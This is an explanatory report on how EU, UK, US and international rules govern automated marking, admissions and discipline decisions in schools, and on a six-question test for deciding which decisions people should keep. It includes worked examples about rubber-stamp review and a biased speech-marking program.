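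The marking program that gave Priya 52 would be on the list even though Mrs Hall approved the mark. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page counts systems "proposing grades" for work that contributes to a final result as high-risk. It also counts a learning assistant as high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide grades. A language app that pupils choose for themselves and that leads to no certificate is not on the list.

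Article 6 of the Act exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural task, prepare for a person's assessment, improve work a person has finished, or look for patterns in past decisions. For example, the Commission exempts a calculator that averages a student's marks, and a tool that flags unusual grading for a person to investigate. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which roughly means using data about them to assess their personal characteristics. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

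One example in the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is hard to defend. In it, a supervisor who suspects a student of cheating in an online test uses software to check the suspicion by analysing the student's keystrokes and mouse movements. The Commission exempts this software on the grounds that it improves work a person has already finished. But the supervisor hasn't finished judging the student, and a report that the behaviour is "consistent with cheating" could easily sway the decision. The software also seems to profile the student. The Commission published the draft in May, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and courts may interpret the Act differently.

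The education list leaves out some of the most damaging decisions. The Commission says software that checks homework for plagiarism is not covered, because homework is not a supervised test. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI-text detectors like the one at Australian Catholic University. Punishments aren't on the list either, so a program that recommended suspending Leo would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

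### What the Act requires of people

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the school must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A head who gave Mrs Hall three hours for 300 scripts would struggle to show that she had the necessary support.

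Neither article requires a person to approve each mark. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border work. It has no such rule for education, so a marking program could apparently release results by itself while a trained member of staff monitored it and could step in.

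*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and does too little about how design and context cause the bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning on Mrs Hall's screen, but it can't give her more time because only the school controls that.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. If they ask, the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Priya could therefore learn how the program contributed to her 52, but Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new mark.

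### Most of this starts in December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's member states gave final approval to a delay on 29 June, according to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start for the education uses to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

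The high-risk duties won't apply to a marking program first sold before December 2027 unless the supplier significantly changes its design. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities, which probably include most state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private school could in principle use the old program indefinitely, but suppliers often replace the language model behind a product, which might count as a significant change.

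The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations once had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support it.

It is unclear whether students can already use the right to an explanation. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the right covers only systems classed as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them don't apply until December 2027.

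Since February 2025, schools and universities may not use AI to recognise emotions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. This rules out webcam software that rates how bored pupils look. The text of the ban, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it wouldn't stop a chatbot from noticing distress in what Mert types.

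### The older rule against automated decisions

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

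The GDPR covers marks. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in Nowak (2017) that exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. European data protection authorities give university admissions as an example of a significant effect, and a mark that loses Priya her place probably qualifies too. A school would struggle to rely on her consent, since pupils can't freely refuse to be marked. The GDPR's preamble adds that such decisions should not concern children.

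Article 22 may still apply to the mark even though Mrs Hall clicked to approve it. Under the authorities' guidance, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A teacher who approves a mark in 36 seconds without opening the essay would almost certainly fail that test.

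### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the law might not protect the customer, because the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing.

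The same reasoning could apply to university admissions. Suppose a company scores 2,000 applicants from 0 to 100, and 800 of them score below 40. An admissions officer signs every rejection. At one university, officers admit 4 of the 800, and at another they admit 120 after reading the applications. The first university looks much more like the bank, which, according to the German court, almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If a court agreed, the company's score would count as a decision and would need to fit one of the three exceptions.

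The number of disagreements isn't conclusive, though, because what matters is how much the officers relied on the score. Officers who read every application carefully might still reject 796 of the 800 if the score was very accurate. The first university could measure that reliance by having officers judge a sample of applications without the scores. If, judging by the sample, they would have admitted 90 of the 800, they are probably relying mainly on the score.

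The ruling was about a separate company that supplied a score for decisions about contracts. If a university calculated its own score, there would be no gap between two organisations, and the question would be whether its officers really took part in the decision.

The Court of Justice has also strengthened the right to an explanation under the GDPR. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, it ruled that people affected by an automated decision have a right to know which procedures and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expresses doubt that the AI Act's right to an explanation will add much to the GDPR's. The AI Act's right could help in the common situation where a person reviews the work but still uses the program's result. If Mrs Hall had read Priya's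 essay properly but still used the program's mark, the decision wouldn't be solely automated, so Priya would probably have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. The current article starts from a right not to be subject to automated decisions, while the draft describes when they are allowed. An organisation could also rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This might make it easier for a private university to automate admissions, though applicants could still ask for human intervention. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment and, according to the law firm DLA Piper, was still going through the legislative process when that amendment passed.

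### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 there. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions by machine, but only if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

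These rules apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend or how often she must disagree with the machine, so people could dispute whether a teacher who opened each essay but read only the first page was meaningfully involved.

England's 2020 grades show how an organisation might argue that people were involved in its decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in August 2020 that Ofqual had stated its model did not involve automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board officers took part in decisions about grades. Teachers had ranked their students, but no teacher could review a calculated grade and change it before results day. Under the new test, the question would be whether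 ranking students counts as meaningful involvement in deciding their grades.

Other rules can be stricter than data law. Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker still applies to the qualifications Ofqual regulates, even though the 2025 Act would allow automated marking with safeguards. The ban does not cover a school's own end-of-year tests.

### The United States has no general rule

Federal guidance recommends human judgement but doesn't legally require it. In May 2023, the Department of Education published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning*, whose first recommendation was to keep humans in the loop. It compared good educational AI to an electric bicycle, which the rider controls, rather than a robot vacuum cleaner. The Trump administration closed the office behind that report in March 2025. That July, the department sent schools a letter on how they could spend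 federal grants on AI, including for tutoring and careers advice. It listed "educator-led" among its principles for responsible use.

Older American law protects students better against punishments than against marks. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that before suspending a pupil, a state school must normally tell him what he is accused of, explain the evidence if he denies it and hear his side. If software suspended Leo before anyone had listened to him, the school would very likely violate this rule. Three years later, in *Board of Curators v. Horowitz*, the court required much less procedure for academic decisions. The federal law on student records, FERPA, lets families correct a wrongly recorded grade but not dispute the teacher's judgement behind it. The EU's high-risk list, by contrast, covers marks but leaves out most punishments.

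Some states have gone further:

- **California's community colleges** must have a qualified person as the instructor of record for each course, under a law passed in 2024.
- **Illinois** passed a law in 2025 that forbids community colleges to use AI as the only source of instruction in a course. Lecturers may still use it to support their teaching.
- **California's privacy regulator** has adopted rules for businesses that use automated systems to make decisions about admissions, qualifications, suspensions and expulsions. From January 2027, they must tell people about the system and usually let them opt out or appeal to a person.

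The first two laws require a human teacher but don't require that teacher to mark every essay. The privacy rules define human involvement more precisely than British law does. A reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But the rules apply to businesses, so they don't cover state schools or most non-profit universities.

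Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also covered educational opportunities and provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed it before it took effect.

In September 2026, New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week. These rules cover what students may use and leave open whether a teacher may have software mark a student's work.

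### What UNESCO recommends

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has the clearest principle, though nobody can enforce it. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted by member states in 2021, calls for "final human determination" when a decision's effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. This would cover an expulsion, and probably a mark that loses someone a university place, but not a weekly quiz. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI in education is mostly about how teachers and students use the technology, and recommends a minimum age of 13 for classroom use.

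### Priya's mark under each set of rules

Suppose Mrs Hall approved Priya's mark of 52 in 36 seconds without reading the essay. For the table, also suppose that the mark comes from a state school's own assessment and that no exam regulator has stricter rules.

| Rules | Must a person decide the mark? | What can Priya demand? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in the EU | Yes, unless an exception applies | An explanation, and a challenge to a mark that no one properly reviewed |
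| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No, but a trained person must be able to override the program | An explanation of the program's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK data law | No, if the school provides safeguards | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest the mark |
| US federal law | No | Access to her record and correction of a recording error |
| UNESCO | Yes, if the effect is hard to reverse | Nothing she can enforce |

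If Mrs Hall had instead spent ten minutes on the essay and agreed with the 52, Priya would lose the special EU and UK protections for automated decisions. That makes sense, because a person would already have judged her work. Priya could still use the school's ordinary appeal process.

But the school also has a reason to exaggerate how carefully its teachers review marks. If Mrs Hall clicks "released without full review", she creates evidence that the decision was automated, while clicking "reviewed" makes it look as if the special protections don't apply. Priya can't tell from the mark which description is accurate. If the program recorded how long Mrs Hall had the essay open, an investigator could at least check whether she had time to read it.

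## By what test should a school choose which decisions stay with people?

Where the law leaves it open, a school has to choose which decisions to hand to software. The main proposals differ on whether to base that choice on the presence of a person, the harm a mistake could do, the amount of control the machine has, or a list of forbidden tasks.

### A person in every loop

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023), the U.S. Department of Education asks schools to make "humans in the loop" a key criterion for using AI. The idea was a clear favourite among the more than 700 people who attended the department's listening sessions.

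In *The Department of Education Shouldn’t Treat Human in the Loop*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Diebold objects that involving a person often adds nothing. She points out that people control even a robot vacuum cleaner, the department's example of what to avoid, by deciding where and how it cleans, and that they would only get in its way if they joined in. If an after-school tutoring program needed a person at every step, a child with no adult at home to help with homework might get no help at all.

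Her other example is a 2018 plan for Boston's school buses. Poorer and minority pupils had more often had to start school early, and an algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have spread the better start times evenly across the main racial groups. The district dropped the plan after public protests. The case shows that software can be fairer than the people it replaces, but it is weaker evidence for replacing teachers' judgement, because a bus timetable isn't a judgement about a particular child and officials still had to choose what counted as fair.

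The department's position is also milder than its slogan. It would let a teacher delegate feedback on a maths assignment, or specify what kinds of hints pupils get when working at home. It wants schools to be very careful about delegating decisions with serious consequences, such as placements and disciplinary referrals. In practice, it accepts a person on the loop or over it for routine work, which is close to what Diebold wants.

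Another weakness of the slogan, based on Green's argument about human oversight, is that a person's presence can reassure everyone without improving the decisions. The department itself cites research in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot's instructions even after hearing that it was broken. It also admits that being in the loop could create more work for teachers.

### Dividing decisions by their stakes

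Canada's federal government sorts its automated decisions by the harm they could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four levels, from decisions whose effects are usually "reversible and brief" to those whose effects are "irreversible and perpetual". Before an amendment in June 2025, software could make decisions at the two lower levels without direct human involvement, but a person had to make the final decision at the two upper ones. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the amendment strengthened testing and monitoring. The levels remain, and the higher ones still require more human involvement.

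Officials find a system's level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A system that scores more than half the points falls into one of the two upper levels. The approach is sensible, but a school shouldn't copy the scoring.

One problem is that the points are added together, so low scores for the technology can keep the total low even when the potential harm is severe. The questions about the decision and its impact are worth at most 60 points, or 36% of the total. A system whose mistakes were as harmful and permanent as possible would therefore stay at the second level if it scored nothing elsewhere. This case is extreme, since a system that judges students would also score points for using personal data.

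The other problem is that officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. A school that doesn't know whether a tool works for its pupils should be more cautious than one that does.

### Six levels of automation

In the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021), Inge Molenaar adapts a scale that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system does | What the teacher does | Example |
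|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Full teacher control | Organises nothing | Everything | A lesson from a textbook |
| 1. Teacher assistance | Supplies materials and information | Makes every decision | A dashboard of pupils' progress |
| 2. Partial automation | Takes over particular tasks | Does the rest and monitors the system throughout | Snappet, which picks practice problems |
| 3. Conditional automation | Takes over more tasks and calls the teacher when necessary | Monitors the system and steps in when called | Cognitive Tutor, which picks problems and comments on each step |
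| 4. High automation | Runs the learning within one subject area | Steps in only in exceptional cases | MathSpring, which also helps pupils choose their goals |
| 5. Full automation | Runs the learning in every subject and situation | Nothing | Alelo, a language program, may develop in this direction |

The scale helps a school see how much control it has already given away, and whether the system will alert a teacher when it needs help.

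The level of automation doesn't tell a school how much control to give an AI system. A level 1 dashboard that shows a pupil's name in red might lower her teacher's expectations for a year, while a level 4 maths tutor may do no harm if a pupil uses it for extra practice. Even systems at the same level can differ greatly. Molenaar and colleagues explain that a system with partial automation may comment on one step of a problem, choose the next problem, or set the order of topics. A bad order of topics could waste a term, much longer than the minute a pupil could lose to a bad comment.

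### Banning AI from particular tasks

Some school authorities simply list the tasks that AI may not do. In March 2026, the New York City Department of Education (2026) announced a "traffic light" system for staff. BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use for Teachers* lists the "red" uses, which include decisions about discipline, promotion and a child's course path, as well as counselling and the formal support plans for disabled pupils. The "yellow" uses include translations and looking for trends in student data. According to the Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*, a trained professional must review the output before anyone uses it with pupils.

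The March list described AI-generated data as "advisory only" in grading, which a teacher might have read as permission to look at a suggested mark. The policy for 2026–27 is blunter. Samuels, in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, tells families that AI may not be used for grading, behaviour monitoring or decisions about students. (These rules for staff are separate from the city's ban on younger pupils' use of generative AI.)

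Washington, DC divides these decisions differently. In September, the city's education agency published a model policy that schools can adapt (OSSE, 2026). It rules out AI for discipline decisions and for deciding which pupils qualify for special-education plans. Staff may use AI, with safeguards, to grade work and draft the wording of those plans. Common Sense Media is stricter about documents and would keep AI out of progress reports too, but it advises schools that use AI anyway to apply extra scrutiny.

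A list is easy to follow because a teacher doesn't have to estimate the harm from a mistake before using a chatbot, but it is easy to get round. A school that bans AI from writing behaviour plans may still let a teacher ask for "a few ideas" about a boy who keeps throwing food, and those ideas may become the plan. A list also stays the same when a tool improves, unless someone revises it.

### Six questions to ask instead

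A school can combine the strengths of these proposals by asking six questions about each decision:

1. **How bad is an error?** The school should consider mistakes in both directions, such as a missed case of abuse and a false report.
2. **Can the school undo it?** It can easily correct a mark in May, but by September another student may have the university place.
3. **Can the student challenge it?** She has to know about the decision, understand the reasons and reach someone who can change it in time.
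4. **Does the answer depend on knowing the student?** Hannah's tutor might know that her grandmother raised her, which the university's list of relatives would miss.
5. **Has anyone tested the tool on students like these?** The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) warn that AI tools can misread the needs of pupils from under-represented backgrounds. Official approval may not settle the matter. New York's review of new tools covers privacy and security, but not yet bias or effectiveness.
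6. **Would a reviewer have the time and standing to overrule it?** The U.S. Department of Education says teachers need protection from adverse consequences when they overrule a system. A trainee who has to justify every disagreement to the head will probably stop disagreeing.

The table applies the questions to six decisions. The last two columns are rough judgements, which a school should replace with its own evidence.

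| Decision | How bad is an error? | Can the school undo it? | Can the student challenge it? | Does it depend on knowing the student? | Tests on similar students? | Time and standing to overrule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback | Minor | Yes, next lesson | Yes, if she notices | A little | Some | For a sample |
| Coursework mark | Serious if it counts | Yes, until someone relies on it | Yes, if she gets reasons | Rarely | Results vary widely | If the school sets time aside |
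| Extension request | Minor if granted, serious if refused | Yes, before the deadline | Yes, if someone replies quickly | Often | Probably none | For refusals |
| Cheating allegation | Serious | Partly | Yes, but it may take months | Often | Few on ordinary coursework | If there are few flags |
| Exclusion (suspension or expulsion) | Very serious | Partly | Yes, but perhaps after missing lessons | Yes | Probably none | Yes, because cases are rare |
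| Response to a disclosure of abuse | Very serious either way | Often not | Perhaps not, if she is young or afraid | Yes | Very few | If trained staff are available |

The school should choose by how serious errors would be and how easily they could be undone, rather than by adding up the answers as the Canadian questionnaire does. If errors are minor and easy to undo, the tool can act alone while staff check a sample. If they are serious or hard to undo, a person should decide, however well the tool does on the other questions. The school can then use the answers about testing and time to judge whether the tool's advice is worth having and whether a teacher's approval is a real check.

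By this test, a chatbot can give practice feedback by itself. A person should give any coursework mark that counts towards a result, with the machine's mark as a separate check. Knowing the student doesn't help the marker and can be a disadvantage, because the mark should depend on the work. Marking is therefore the easiest serious decision to automate later, if local tests show that the machine marks the best and worst work accurately.

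The other decisions are easier to split between software and people. As in Hannah's case, software can grant extensions and leave a tutor to decide any request that might be refused. A detector's score can prompt a conversation, but a person should decide whether to accuse the student. Before excluding a pupil, the head should hear his side and reach her own view.

A disclosure of abuse needs speed as well as judgement, so a chatbot should alert trained staff at once, without waiting for anyone's approval, and leave the response to them.

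### Where the proposals give different answers

None of the proposals would leave an exclusion to software. They disagree more about practice feedback, marks, support plans and monitoring.

New York keeps generative AI away from younger pupils mainly because the city thinks it can interfere with human contact and hands-on learning, which matter for young children. The six questions would miss this objection because they are about errors. A school that shares the city's view could reject a chatbot even if all its hints were perfect. Diebold would probably answer that a hint from a machine is better than none for a child working alone. This is partly a dispute about values, but researchers could also find out whether the chatbot replaces time with people or time spent stuck on a problem.

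New York and Washington also disagree about marks. Their disagreement depends partly on facts, such as how often the software is wrong and how many of its errors teachers would catch. If a district showed that teachers marked more accurately with the software than without it, the case for a ban would be weaker. Some case would remain, because some people, like the pupils who wanted their teacher to see their jokes, think a student who has written an essay deserves a human reader.

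The disagreement over disabled pupils' support plans is about whether drafting one is part of making the decision. Washington separates the wording from the question of who qualifies. New York wants qualified professionals to develop the whole document. The U.S. Department of Education was more hopeful in 2023 and thought automation might help with the time-consuming work of coordinating these plans.

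A district could test whether drafts influence the people who edit them. It could produce AI drafts for old cases, remove one important support from each, and ask experienced staff to finish the plans. If staff usually put the missing support back, Washington's distinction is reasonable. If they often leave it out, the draft is determining part of the decision. The result would matter to many schools, since Laird and colleagues found that AI help with these plans is already common.

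Monitoring raises a clearer conflict of values. Washington's policy rules out AI for physical surveillance but allows it, with safeguards, to monitor what pupils do on school devices. New York prohibits behavioural monitoring. Better evidence about false alarms and how many pupils get help would narrow the disagreement, but people who accept the same figures could still disagree about how much privacy to give up for a chance of finding one child in danger.

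### When small choices add up

The hardest objection to dividing decisions by their stakes is that people may not know the stakes in advance. The U.S. Department of Education warns that achievement gaps could widen if software speeds up some pupils and slows down others based on incomplete data or biased assumptions. Each change of pace would look like low-stakes practice feedback, but together the changes could decide who gets into the advanced class.

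In an invented example, Nadia and her classmate Tom use a maths program that marks their spoken answers. Each week it sets three problems. Pupils who get all three right move on to the next unit, and the rest repeat the current one. Both Nadia and Tom answer 90% of problems correctly, but the program mishears one in ten of Nadia's correct answers because of her accent, so it counts only 81% of her answers as correct.

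- Tom's chance of moving on each week is 0.9³, or 73%. Over 36 weeks, he completes about 26 units.
- Nadia's chance is 0.81³, or 53%. She completes about 19.

If the school offers the advanced class to everyone who has completed 24 units, Tom will probably get in and Nadia probably won't. Repeating any one unit did her little harm, and she was unlikely to appeal against it. A teacher who approved each step might not have noticed a problem, because pupils often repeat a unit.

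New York's ban on letting AI decide a child's course path would help only if someone noticed that a program was doing so. The city's limits on time may be more useful, whatever their original purpose, because a program that a pupil uses for 20 minutes a week has less influence on her progress than one that runs all her maths lessons. The five AI tools the city is piloting in high schools are expected to be used for between about 15 minutes and one class period a week, and each student may take part in only one pilot.

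The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat accepts that officials can't fully anticipate a system's risks while developing it, so it requires them to review their assessment regularly and suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people. The US Department of Education wants teachers to see which pupils keep getting remedial work. It notes that some products chose a pupil's next task based only on her last three maths problems and didn't consider, for example, whether she had a disability plan.

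A school could compare pupils' progress every term, including by first language and disability, and look into any large gaps. If it uses that progress to place pupils, it should treat the placement as a new decision and answer the six questions again. Before choosing pupils for the advanced class, a teacher could give everyone the same written test. Nadia and Tom would probably get similar marks, and the teacher would then have reason to ask why the program had put Nadia seven units behind.
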